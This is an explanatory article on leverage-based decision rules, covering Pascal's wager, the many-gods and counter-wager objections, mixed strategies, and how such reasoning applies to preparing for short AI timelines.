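# Many-gods and counter-wager objections to leverage-based decision rules

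## Expected value, wagers and leverage

Under a leverage-based decision rule, a person choosing under uncertainty gives most weight to the possibilities in which their choice would make the most difference. They may act on a hypothesis they think is probably false, because much more depends on the act if the hypothesis is true. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, gave the best-known argument of this form, for believing in God. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now argue similarly that we should prepare as if very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, even if a later date is more likely.

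The standard reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection, which is that other gods are possible and some of them might punish the belief he recommends. The reply also works outside religion, where it becomes a counter-wager. This is an argument that the recommended act would do comparable harm under some other hypothesis, and that this harm cancels the case for the act. Whether it does depends on the arithmetic behind the original argument.

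### Expected value

Decision theory describes a choice by listing the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the utility of each act's outcome in each state, which is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. An act's expected value is the sum of its utilities across the states, each multiplied by the probability of that state. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected value.

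The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin game that costs a dollar to play. Heads pays three dollars and tails pays nothing, so the player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind. If the coin is fair and the player values money at face value, the expected value of playing is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2. Declining is worth 0, so the player should play. If the prize were two dollars instead, the possible gain and the possible loss would both be one dollar, and playing would be worth 0, the same as declining. When critics of wager arguments speak of cancelling, they have in mind this pattern of equal chances of an equal gain and an equal loss.

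An expected value is an average, and no single round of the three-dollar game leaves anyone fifty cents richer. A bet can also be good even if the player will probably lose. Suppose the player rolls a die instead of tossing a coin, a ticket still costs a dollar, and only a six pays, returning twelve dollars. The player loses five times out of six, but the expected value of playing is (1/6 × 11) + (5/6 × −1) = 1, twice that of the three-dollar coin game. Every wager argument relies on the fact that a large enough prize makes up for long odds.

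### Pascal's decision table

In his unfinished *Pensées*, Pascal starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. But everyone has to live one way or the other, so "you must wager. It is not optional." He first argues that a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not. He then has an imagined opponent object, "I may perhaps wager too much," since a person who lives religiously does give something up if there is no God.

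Pascal's answer is to compare the size of the stake with the size of the prize. At first he treats God's existence as an even chance, like a coin toss, and argues that a gambler would be foolish not to risk one life to win three on such terms. But the prize on offer is an eternity of happiness, and with a prize that large the even chance turns out to be unnecessary. This last step is the argument that philosophers usually call Pascal's wager, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in a table of utilities:

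| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be any finite numbers. The expected value of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁). This is infinite if p is positive, because a positive number times infinity is infinite, and adding a finite number leaves it infinite. The expected value of wagering against God is (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value, whether p is one half or one in a trillion.

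On the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero, the infinite term drops out of the calculation only if the probability that God exists is exactly zero. The choice then depends on whether f₁, the value of an earthly life spent as a believer, is greater than f₃, the value of one spent as an unbeliever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing in the argument implies that it is, so the wager gives a strict atheist no reason to believe. Anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that God exists should wager for God, provided they accept the table and the rule of maximising expected value.

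Infinity makes the argument dramatic, but much of it survives without infinity. Put a large finite reward R in the top left cell. Some rearranging shows that wagering for God has the higher expected value exactly when

p × (R − f₂) > (1 − p) × (f₃ − f₁).

The wager is worth taking if its gain if God exists, multiplied by the probability that he does, exceeds its cost if he does not, multiplied by the probability that he does not. If the cost is 1 unit and the gain is 1,000, any probability above 1 in 1,001 is enough. If the gain is a million, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The required probability approaches zero as the gain grows, and an infinite gain is the limiting case. Arguments about AI involve finite gains, so a low enough probability can still defeat the wager. In Pascal's version, only a probability of zero is low enough.

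### Leverage

The bracketed quantities in that inequality are examples of leverage, which is the difference an agent's action would make if a given hypothesis were true. Leverage is positive if the action helps and negative if it backfires. Wagering for God has a leverage of R − f₂ if he exists and f₁ − f₃ if he does not. The second value is negative whenever a religious life is worse on balance than a non-religious one.

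A wager argument, in these terms, is an argument for acting on a hypothesis because of what is at stake if it is true, and not because it is likely. The general rule behind such arguments takes three steps. List hypotheses H₁, H₂, … Hₙ that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. For each act, multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the value of the act under that hypothesis, and add the products:

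EV(act) = P(H₁) × V(act, H₁) + P(H₂) × V(act, H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) × V(act, Hₙ).

The agent then chooses the act with the highest sum. This is an expected value calculation with hypotheses in place of the faces of a coin. Like the coin game, it assumes that the act does not change which hypothesis is true. The agent can also use leverage instead of value, measuring each act against a fixed baseline such as doing nothing. This subtracts the same amount from every act's total, so their ranking does not change.

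Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night, and the householder thinks there is a 98% chance that burnt toast set it off and a 2% chance that the house is on fire. Getting up to look loses 1 unit of value in sleep if it was toast and saves 1,000 units if there is a fire. The fire hypothesis therefore contributes 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to the expected value of getting up, and the toast hypothesis contributes 0.98 × −1 = −0.98. The total is positive, so getting up is the better choice by expected value even though a fire is unlikely. In general, the less probable of two hypotheses contributes more to the sum when the ratio of its leverage to the other's is greater than the odds against it. At odds of 99 to 1 against, it needs more than 99 times the leverage.

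A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference has zero leverage, so it drops out of the calculation however probable it is. Ross (2006) uses a closely related idea in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*. Ross argues that when choosing an ethical theory to act on, we should consider both each theory's probability and its "disparity", the gap between the value of the best option according to the theory and the average value of the others. A theory on which no action is better than any other has zero disparity, so Ross concludes that we must reject it as a basis for action regardless of its probability.

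None of this is a reason to believe the high-stakes hypothesis. The householder who goes downstairs still thinks it was the toast. Acting on a hypothesis is easy to confuse with believing it, since a person who spends years preparing for an event may come to expect it. In *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, Baumann (2020) discusses several wagers (for instance, that the world contains more sentient beings than we know of, or that the long-term future is easier to change than it looks) and stresses the need to distinguish wagers from actual probabilities. Baumann concludes that such arguments justify moderate shifts in what we do, but that nobody should take them at face value.

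### Acting as if AI will arrive soon

AI timelines are beliefs about when AI will have transformative effects on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the scale of change with AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. "Short" timelines put this within a few years, and "long" ones put it a decade or more away. Ord thinks the evidence supports neither camp. His own estimate has a midpoint of 2038, an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, and about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

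Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI comes soon and a four in five chance that it comes late. A research team can aim its work at either case. Work aimed at an early arrival gains 10 units if AI comes soon, work aimed at a late arrival gains 2 units if AI comes late, and work aimed at the wrong case gains nothing.

| | AI comes soon (20%) | AI comes late (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
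| Work aimed at "soon" | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Work aimed at "late" | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

The team thinks a late arrival is four times as likely as an early one, but it has five times the leverage in the early case, so preparing for an early arrival has the higher expected value. With these gains, preparing for a late arrival becomes better once the probability of an early one drops below one in six. The same happens if enough other teams follow the same advice, because each newcomer to a crowded problem adds less, and a fall in the early-case gain from 10 units to 8 already produces a tie. The rule therefore selects the best use of the next unit of effort, which is compatible with a whole field dividing its effort between the two cases. Ord similarly wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge, putting somewhat more into short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant.

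Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy given a timeline, setting aside how probable that timeline is. It reports two usual reasons for thinking that leverage is higher if AI comes soon. The first is that short timelines are more neglected, so each person who prepares for them contributes a larger share of the total effort. The second is that they carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

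Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives an early formal version of the argument from neglect. He compares safety work on a problem we might face soon, meaning within two decades of 2015, with work on one we might face later, in the five decades after that. He sets the value of a little extra work on either problem equal to the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. He argues that because nobody knows how hard these problems are, the chance of success should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. The benefit of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline, so an extra unit does a tenth as much good on a problem that will receive ten times as much work.

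The comparison between the two problems then depends on three ratios, for which Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that AI soon is 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that work done today is 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem because people can see more clearly what will be useful, and that the later problem will receive 10 times as much total work. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable despite its lower probability. A rival model, in which work today attracts more work later, slightly favors the later problem. Cotton-Barratt took the two models together as weak support for giving more attention to early arrival, and warned that swapping one colleague's guesses for another's could reverse the result.

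### The entries a wager leaves out

The table for the research team contains two zeros, and the argument depends heavily on one of them. Assigning 0 to work aimed at "soon" in the world where AI comes late assumes that the work is merely wasted there. Suppose instead that it does half a unit of damage. The late case is four times as probable, so the damage adds 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 to the sum, and the total for the work falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Damage one twentieth the size of the possible gain is therefore enough to eliminate the work's advantage, and any greater damage reverses the advice.

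To apply the rule, an agent needs a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility, and has to know whether the act helps or harms under each one and roughly by how much. A probability and a large prize are not enough. People who offer wager arguments usually describe only the hypotheses under which the act helps. Pascal's table has one column for the God he has in mind and one for everything else. The second column assigns a harmless finite payoff to wagering on God, although it includes rival gods who might reward and punish quite differently.

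Such hypotheses are easy to leave out because the list has no natural end. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* describes a "naming game" in which, whenever someone puts forward a claim with high stakes and a low probability, others can almost always name more claims of the same kind. A critic of a wager can therefore accept the rule as it stands, name a hypothesis under which the recommended act does great harm, and add it to the sum.

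## The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

The French philosopher Denis Diderot answered Pascal with a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates as "An Imam could reason just as well this way." A Muslim can promise an infinite reward for belief in Islam, point to the same uncertainty about God, and conclude that everyone should become a Muslim. Pascal's reasoning then supports two religions that nobody can follow at once.

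Diderot had already stated the general principle in a discussion of martyrs in his *Pensées philosophiques* (1746). He observed that fanaticism and true religion both have martyrs, and that an argument that proves something for two parties proves it for neither. The encyclopedia also dates the remark about the imam to 1746, but it more likely belongs to the sequel, published only in 1770, because Alan Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) cites it as number 59, and number 59 of the 1746 book is about the proofs of Christianity. The sequel certainly contains the same style of argument. In its English version, *Thoughts on Religion*, Diderot asks why the miracles of Jesus should be true and those of Mohammed false.

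Voltaire also disliked the wager, but for its tone. He found it "a bit indecent and childish" to talk of gambling, losses and winnings on so grave a subject. This complaint would apply even if only one god were possible.

Diderot's point is that Pascal's column for "God does not exist" includes cases where other gods exist, and later philosophers gave examples. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1982 that salvation might be found only in the church of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile had shown in 1966 that the examples need not come from real religions. For every real number x, we can describe a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else. Nobody worships these gods, but the wager as Pascal stated it doesn't require a god to have worshippers.

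### The two-gods table

Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, turns Diderot's remark into a table. One possible god saves all Christians and nobody else, and another does the same for Muslims. Those who miss salvation cease to exist at death, so their payoffs are finite. Let c, m and n be the positive probabilities of the three columns, and let f₁ to f₇ be any finite numbers.

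| | Christian-favoring god exists (c) | Muslim-favoring god exists (m) | No god exists (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ |
| Choose Islam | f₃ | ∞ | f₄ |
| Choose neither | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ |

The expected values of the three rows are:

- Christianity: (c × ∞) + (m × f₁) + (n × f₂) = ∞
- Islam: (c × f₃) + (m × ∞) + (n × f₄) = ∞
- Neither: (c × f₅) + (m × f₆) + (n × f₇) = a finite number

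If c is 10% and m is 1%, Christianity and Islam still tie, and they would also tie if the percentages were swapped. Anyone who accepts this table therefore has no reason to prefer Christianity to Islam, but has an infinitely strong reason to choose one of them, because unbelief is the only row with a finite value. Diderot's remark is thus an objection to Pascal's case for Catholicism but not a defense of atheism.

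Duncan deliberately keeps the table small. He could have divided the Christian-favoring god into one who saves only Catholics, one who saves only Baptists, and so on. Each new column would add another faith to the tie without changing the result for unbelief.

### Three kinds of added god

A rival hypothesis also has high stakes but recommends a different act from the wager. A god who favors Muslims is a rival to Pascal's in this sense. But if that god exists, a person who became a Christian on Pascal's advice is no worse off than if they had remained an unbeliever, apart from some finite difference in their earthly life. Gods who reward another faith therefore damage the wager only by leaving it without a unique recommendation.

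A critic can defend unbelief by adding an inclusive god who saves Christians, Muslims and unbelievers alike. Every option then has a possible infinite payoff, and therefore infinite expected value, so belief loses its advantage. Michael Martin's "atheist's wager" of 1990 relies on such a god. Martin supposes that a benevolent god would give heaven to anyone who lived a good life, whether or not they believed.

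Duncan thinks defenders of Pascal have a plausible reply. An unbeliever reaches heaven only if the inclusive god exists, whereas a Christian reaches it if either the inclusive god or the Christian-favoring god exists. If the inclusive god has a probability of 5% and the Christian-favoring god 10%, the unbeliever has a 5% chance of salvation and the Christian has 15%. An inclusive god treats everyone the same, so it gives nobody a reason to choose one option over another and is not strictly a rival. Belief has zero leverage if such a god exists, so with a finite prize this possibility would not affect the comparison. It matters here only because an infinite prize gives both options infinite expected value, regardless of the difference between 5% and 15%.

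The unbeliever does better to add a god who saves unbelievers and annihilates everyone else, which Duncan calls the skeptic-favoring god. With this column in the table, each of the three options wins the infinite prize under exactly one of the three gods. Adding the column doesn't make the unbeliever a kind of theist, because they only have to admit some chance that this god exists.

The skeptic-favoring god is a mirror hypothesis, a rival under which the act the wager recommends does comparable harm. If this god exists, a person who takes Pascal's advice loses the infinite reward they would have won by ignoring it. Mackie and Martin both used such a god, Martin in a 1983 article, *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*. Duncan reports that Jeff Jordan, a defender of the wager, traces the idea to Leslie Stephen in 1898. David Hume had come close to it much earlier, without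 mentioning Pascal. He suggested that if God took offence at human folly, only the philosophical skeptics, who suspend judgment out of modesty about their own abilities, would earn his indulgence.

A critic can also suppose that the mirror god torments believers for ever. The believer's row then contains a positive probability of ∞ and a positive probability of −∞, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined, so the rule of maximising expected value cannot rank belief at all. A jealous god of another faith can have the same effect if he punishes worshippers of false gods more severely than he punishes doubters. He would count as a mirror god, even though he also favours a religion of his own.

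### Oppy's list of gods

Graham Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, uses a longer list of gods, partly taken from Paul Bartha, a defender of the wager. The last column below gives the effect on a choice between wagering for Pascal's God and not believing in any god.

| God | Whom the god rewards | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Jealous | Only those who wager for it | None, unless it is Pascal's God |
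| Very Nice | Everyone | Removes the advantage of belief |
| Nice | Those who wager for it or for certain other gods | Depends on who is included |
| Very Perverse | Everyone except those who wager for it | Removes the advantage of belief, unless it is Pascal's God |
| Perverse | Those who wager for certain other gods, but not for it | Depends on who is included |
| Indifferent | Nobody | None |

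The Very Perverse god turns away its own followers and nobody else. Christians do not follow it, so it saves them along with atheists, and in the choice between Christianity and atheism it is equivalent to the Very Nice god. It would turn away Christians and save atheists, the reverse of what Pascal's wager assumes, only if the god Christians worship is himself Very Perverse.

Oppy gives an example with thirteen possible states of the world: one with no god, and twelve that each contain a different god. In ten of the thirteen, a person who wagers on the Jealous god and a person who wagers on no god get the same result. Both are saved in three of these states and neither is saved in the other seven. The Jealous god saves only its own follower. The last two states contain Perverse gods. One saves the unbeliever and turns away the follower of the Jealous god, and this is the only state in which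 wagering on no god gives the better result. The other saves the follower of the Jealous god and turns away the unbeliever, so it strengthens the case for wagering on the Jealous god.

The division into three kinds is incomplete, because a critic who may invent hostile gods must also allow allied ones. Gods should also be sorted by how they treat someone who takes the recommended act compared with someone who takes the alternative, rather than by temperament, so the same god can be a mirror for one choice and irrelevant to another.

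The first of the two gods Oppy adds belongs to a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who each reward people for wagering on any member of the group. If Pascal's God is not a member, the cartel is another rival to him, with several gods a person could wager on. If he is a member, Pascal's follower gains nothing by choosing him over the others.

Oppy's second addition is a god who rewards virtue but refuses to reward any act based on a Pascalian calculation. Oppy finds this god easier to understand than some of the others, since it might value integrity. William James had raised a similar worry about Pascal's own God, who might not welcome people who tried to believe for such mercenary reasons. The possibility of this god counts against wagering but not against belief, because a person who came to faith in some other way has done nothing to offend it. It is also an odd reason to refuse the wager,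 because a person who refuses after working out that refusing has the higher expected value has made the kind of calculation that the god will not reward. Oppy suspects a paradox here.

### Why infinite rewards make the objection so strong

A critic who objects that an ordinary bet could go wrong has to show that this is likely enough to matter. A one in a trillion chance of losing a house, for example, is no reason to turn down a good mortgage. When the stakes are infinite, the critic doesn't have to show this, because the size of a positive probability no longer affects the expected value. A newly invented god with any positive probability adds as much to the expected value of an act as a god with two billion worshippers.

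Duncan calls a many-gods objection "ambitious" if it is supposed to defeat the wager whenever the skeptic-favoring god has any probability above zero. Pascal has little basis for objecting to this reasoning, since he used the same arithmetic to make the probability of his own God irrelevant. The argument is as follows, with an asterisk on each premise that defenders of the wager attack.

1. Rationality requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, if there is one.
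2. \* Salvation has infinite value, and infinity times any positive probability is infinity.
3. The existence of a god who saves only unbelievers is not a contradiction.
4. \* A rational agent gives some positive probability to anything that is not a contradiction.
5. Therefore unbelief has infinite expected value (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Wagering for God has an expected value no greater than that (from 2).
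7. \* If two acts tie for the highest expected value, rationality does not require either of them.
8. Therefore rationality does not require anyone to wager for God.

Philosophers call Premise 4 regularity. Its supporters think it is dogmatic to give zero probability to something possible, because under the usual rules for revising beliefs, no later evidence could raise that probability. Hájek remarks that Pascal should welcome regularity because it offers a quick defence of his assumption that God's existence has a positive probability. But a defender of the wager who relies on regularity must also give a positive probability to the existence of the skeptic-favoring god.

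Premise 4 is probably too strong as a claim about everything possible. Cargile's gods are as numerous as the real numbers, and Oppy points out that nobody can give each of so many gods a positive probability, because the total would exceed 100%. Some endless lists avoid this problem. Richard Gale imagined a god who saves only believers who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on without end. Oppy shows that all of them can have positive probability if the first gets 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, since these fractions add up to 1. In any case, the critic needs only one skeptic-favoring god, so a defender has to explain why that particular god deserves a probability of zero, perhaps because no tradition supports it or because it is a less simple idea than a perfect being.

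Giving the unwanted god an infinitesimal probability (greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction) does not obviously help. In Oppy's system, the product of an infinite value and an infinitesimal probability is undefined. The expected value of unbelief would then be undefined, so the agent could not say that belief is better.

Duncan attacks premises 2 and 7 in a different way. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. A lottery ticket called SAFE BET wins if someone draws a black marble, and one called LONG SHOT wins if the marble is white. If the prize is a million dollars, everybody will want SAFE BET. If the prize is salvation, with infinite value, the two tickets have the same expected value, and by premise 7 it is not irrational to take LONG SHOT. Duncan finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Some defenders add a rule that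 breaks ties in favor of the act most likely to win the prize. Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a finite number as large as one likes. Either change makes the probability of each god matter again, so he concludes that the ambitious objection fails.

That verdict needs qualifying, because the absurdity comes from the arithmetic of infinity, which the critic borrowed from Pascal to show its consequences. If the lottery is a reason to give up that arithmetic, the original wager has to change too, since neither repair is in Pascal's text. The ambitious objection succeeds against the argument Pascal gave, but not against the improved versions his defenders have built since, which need some account of how probable the different gods are.

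### Mixed strategies

Hájek has an objection that uses the same arithmetic without adding any gods. He builds on earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Suppose that Pascal is right about everything in his table, and that a person decides to toss a fair coin, wagering for God on heads and against God on tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy, because it leaves the choice between the available acts to chance. Its expected value is

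(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite number) = ∞,

which is the same as the expected value of wagering for God outright. Rolling a die and wagering only on a six does equally well, and so does waiting to see whether a lottery ticket wins. Hájek goes further. Whatever a person does today, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God, even if they ignore the whole question and go out for a beer. That chance times infinity is infinity. So if Pascal's premises are true, every act open to a rational agent has the same expected value, and the wager gives no advice at all.

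According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley Monton has replied on Pascal's behalf. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God and gets tails is back where they started, and if it was rational to toss the coin once, it is rational to toss it again. Heads will come up eventually with probability 1, so the person will end up wagering for God. Robertson answered with a mixed strategy that avoids this result. A person rolls a die with four sides, then one with nine, then one with sixteen, and so on through the square numbers, and wagers for God only if a particular face comes up. The chance of missing every time is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches 1/2, so a person could follow the strategy for ever and still have an even chance of never wagering. Kenny Easwaran and Monton then showed that with uncountably many rolls the probability of wagering is 1 again,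 but they concede that nobody could physically carry this out.

The many-gods objection disputes Pascal's decision table on the ground that it has too few columns. Hájek accepts the table, the positive probability of God's existence and the rule of maximising expected value, but argues that the conclusion still does not follow. He could also be seen as disputing the table, since he adds rows for the coin and the die. He answers that mixed strategies are standard in decision theory and are available given any list of acts, and he admits that the classification may not matter much.

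The difference matters more once a defender repairs the arithmetic, for example by breaking ties between infinite expected values in favor of the act most likely to win salvation. If Pascal's God is the only candidate and has probability p, wagering outright gives a chance of p. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager gives about half that, even allowing for a small chance of coming to God later in some other way. The defender can therefore favor wagering outright without knowing p. But if there might also be a god who favors skeptics, the choice between Christianity and unbelief depends on which god is more probable. The tie-breaking rule doesn't settle that, so the defender needs a reason to think Pascal's God is the more probable one.

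## Attempts to exclude or outweigh the rival gods

Some defenders of the wager try to exclude rival gods from Pascal's decision table, while others include them and argue that Pascal's God is still the better bet. Excluding a rival is hard as long as the prize is infinite, because the rival's probability has to be exactly zero.

### Gods without a tradition

Jeff Jordan, a defender of the wager, would exclude any god that a philosopher made up. As Pasternack (2012) summarizes his case in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*, a god belongs in the decision table only if it has "the backing of a living tradition". Jordan regards earlier generations as our "epistemic peers", so he gives weight to a religion's having survived their scrutiny, which invented gods have never faced. He calls the invented gods "maximally implausible" and compares them to a tossed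 coin landing on its edge, a possibility that everyone sensibly ignores.

In *Pascal's Wager Revisited* (1998), Jordan argues that a person may give such gods a probability of zero, which means rejecting regularity. His example is Jones, who can reasonably be certain that she had parents even though it is logically possible that she had none. Jordan admits that anyone who rules out possibilities in this way is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. He accepts the risk because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

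Jordan's "ecumenical" wager favors traditional theism over atheism and leaves the choice of religion to other arguments, so he does not expect his filter to single out Christianity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* reply that a machine, rather than a god, might give everyone infinite pleasure whatever they believe. But no tradition supports the idea of such a machine either, so this reply succeeds only if the filter fails for some other reason.

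A better reply is that restricting the wager to traditional options still leaves too many. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, points out that Buddhism and other sincerely held religions survive the restriction. Pasternack adds universalism, the doctrine that everyone reaches heaven, which Origen and Gregory of Nyssa held in the early Church and some Quakers and Unitarians revived after the Reformation. Because the universalist god is inclusive, this old and respectable doctrine is enough by itself to remove the ecumenical wager's advantage.

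Pasternack also doubts that a tradition's age counts for much. Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton, but he did not know the principle of inertia, which undermines his argument that motion requires a First Mover. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. Pasternack and Saka both note that the first Christians and the first Muslims had no tradition behind them, so by Jordan's standard they should have rejected their own religions.

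These replies show that tradition is weak evidence, not that it is no evidence. Pasternack's standard example of an invented god saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors, and he reports that he and Saka made this god up in conversation. That is a fairly good reason to think it less probable than a god whom millions of people claim to have encountered. But it doesn't justify a probability of zero, and only zero would exclude the god while the prize is infinite. People ignore the chance that a coin will land on its edge because little depends on it, but they would stop ignoring it if someone offered them eternal happiness for calling it correctly. An atheist could also borrow Jordan's rule that a person may give zero probability to a god for whom they see no credible evidence. An atheist who sees none for Christianity could then give zero probability to Pascal's God.

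Jordan partly accepts this. He says the wager persuades only people for whom Pascal's God is a "live hypothesis", meaning one they could adopt without revising much of what they believe. Many people could become theists on these terms but not Druids. Duncan objects that an agent with any evidence for a hypothesis should give it a positive probability, whether or not it feels live.

### The simplest god

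In 1989, William Lycan and George Schlesinger proposed simplicity as a different filter. According to Armour-Garb's *Betting on God* (1999), they compare the choice among equally probable gods to a scientist's choice among theories that all fit the data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and a scientist draws the simplest. The wagerer should likewise prefer the simplest god, and a perfect being takes fewer words to describe than a god with particular preferences.

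Armour-Garb argues that this strategy fails, although he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. First, a simple description of a god leaves open whom the god saves. The wager needs a perfect being who rewards belief, but a perfect being who rewards honest doubt is just as simple. Second, scientists who prefer a simple curve don't regard more complex ones as impossible. Simplicity can make one god more probable than another, but the wagerer still needs a rule that makes this difference matter when both offer an infinite prize.

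### Pasternack's four constraints

Pasternack expects a wager that relies on a theological tradition to persuade only people who already sympathize with religion, because an atheist has little reason to respect such a tradition. He looks instead for conditions that anyone who uses a decision table has to accept.

Pasternack starts with stability, the condition that if a given god exists, everyone who makes the same choice must get the same result. Trickster gods such as the Norse Loki fail this condition because they might reward one devotee and reject another on a whim. Pasternack puts a question mark in every cell of the trickster's column, including the one in the traditional God's row, since a trickster could do anything to a Christian. If the column stays in the table, the expected value of Christianity is as unknown as everything else's. Pasternack therefore has to delete the column,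 but not knowing what a god would do doesn't seem to be a reason to assume that the god doesn't exist. The trickster's possible responses could instead be given probabilities, as gamblers do with erratic outcomes.

Outcome plurality requires a god to treat people differently depending on what they choose. This excludes universalism, along with a "diabolical" version in which everyone suffers forever. Pasternack calls universalism "a wasted bet", and his argument here is sound, because a person who chooses the traditional God does as well as a universalist if universalism is true or if there is no god, and does better if the traditional God exists. This is what decision theorists call dominance, and it requires no arithmetic with infinity. The same comparison favors the traditional God over unbelief, provided that earthly life is equally good either way. That comparison fails if the possibilities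 include a god who saves only unbelievers, because the believer does worse if that god exists.

The anti-skepticism constraint excludes gods whose existence would discredit the reasoning that led someone to choose them. Pasternack's example is an evil deceiver, borrowed from Descartes, who tampers with people's arithmetic but rewards those who affirm him. Someone who chose this god because of a calculation would be accepting that their calculations are unreliable, which Pasternack calls a performative contradiction. He extends the point to the slipper god. If wearing purple slippers really were the most important thing in life, human judgments of value would be so badly wrong that the wagerer could not even trust the judgment that heaven is worth having.

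If slippers are instead as trivial as they seem, the universe is unjust, because a cruel person in the right shade of purple goes to heaven and a kind person whose slippers are slightly too blue does not. Pasternack responds to this case with Immanuel Kant's view that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which people ultimately receive happiness in proportion to their moral worth. Choosing an unjust god would contradict that presupposition. Pasternack acknowledges that this argument works only if Kant's view, or something like it, is right. The argument may also exclude too much, since a god who saves people for their beliefs does not obviously distribute happiness by moral worth. Pasternack mentions several philosophers who find Kant's idea of divine justice hard to reconcile with Christian forgiveness.

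Another weakness of the arguments from contradiction is that they concern a person who chooses the strange god and so commits to its existence. A rival god can undermine the wager even if no one chooses it. A Christian who has never thought of affirming the deceiver still loses if the deceiver exists and punishes Christians. Pasternack shows that some rows of the table are poor choices, but the many-gods objection depends on the columns, which represent the gods that might exist.

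The skeptic-favoring god satisfies all four constraints. It follows a stable policy, treats people differently, and need not deceive anyone. If it values honesty about evidence, its demands aren't petty either. Unbelievers can benefit from it without affirming anything. Pasternack says that a sincere wagerer cannot choose a god who forbids wagering, but a person can decline to wager without choosing that god. He aims to shift the burden to critics, so that they have to test each new god against the constraints before using it, and doesn't claim a complete rebuttal.

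### The likelier route to heaven

Amanda Askell (2012), in *Common Objections to Pascal's Wager*, keeps the rival gods in the decision table. In an example that parallels Duncan's lottery tickets, she imagines St Peter offering a choice of two doors, one that leads to heaven and one that gives a one in a billion chance of it. Askell argues that anyone with even the slightest preference for the first door should also prefer the god most likely to bring an infinite reward. She gives the same answer to Hájek's coin-toss and beer examples.

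Maximizing expected value does not produce this preference, so Askell needs the tie-breaking rule as an extra principle. Schlesinger stated the rule in 1994 for acts that offer different probabilities of the same prize. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, observes that it is already an axiom of standard decision theory for finite prizes, but that extending it to infinite ones looks ad hoc without a wider theory to support it. Jordan argues that an agent who allows infinite utilities must break either this axiom or the rule of maximizing expected value, so he advises defenders of the wager to give up infinite utilities.

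Schlesinger's principle also requires equal prizes, but some heavens may be more pleasant than others. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers therefore propose a method for comparing unequal prizes. They assume that a person can experience only a finite amount of happiness at any moment, add up the happiness over a finite period, and compare the totals as the period gets longer. An eternity at 100 units a day then beats an eternity at 1 unit a day, because the first total is always 100 times the second.

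They illustrate the method with a fictional agent, Peter, who divides his credence (degree of belief) among eight simplified worldviews. Under each worldview, followers gain 10 units a year. Non-followers lose 10 units a year under most of them, but lose 20 under Islam and Christianity and nothing under universalism. The payoffs last 100 years under atheism, 10,000 under a view loosely based on Plato, 100 trillion under Buddhism, and forever under the other five.

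| Peter's choice | Credence | Expected value in year 1 | Expected value per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 50% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Universalism | 20% | −6.4 | 0.6 |
| Plato | 10% | −4.4 | 0.6 |
| Buddhism | 10% | −4.4 | 0.6 |
| Mormonism | 3% | −5.8 | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 3% | −5.8 | 1.2 |
| Islam | 3% | −5.5 | 1.5 |
| Christianity | 1% | −6.1 | 0.9 |

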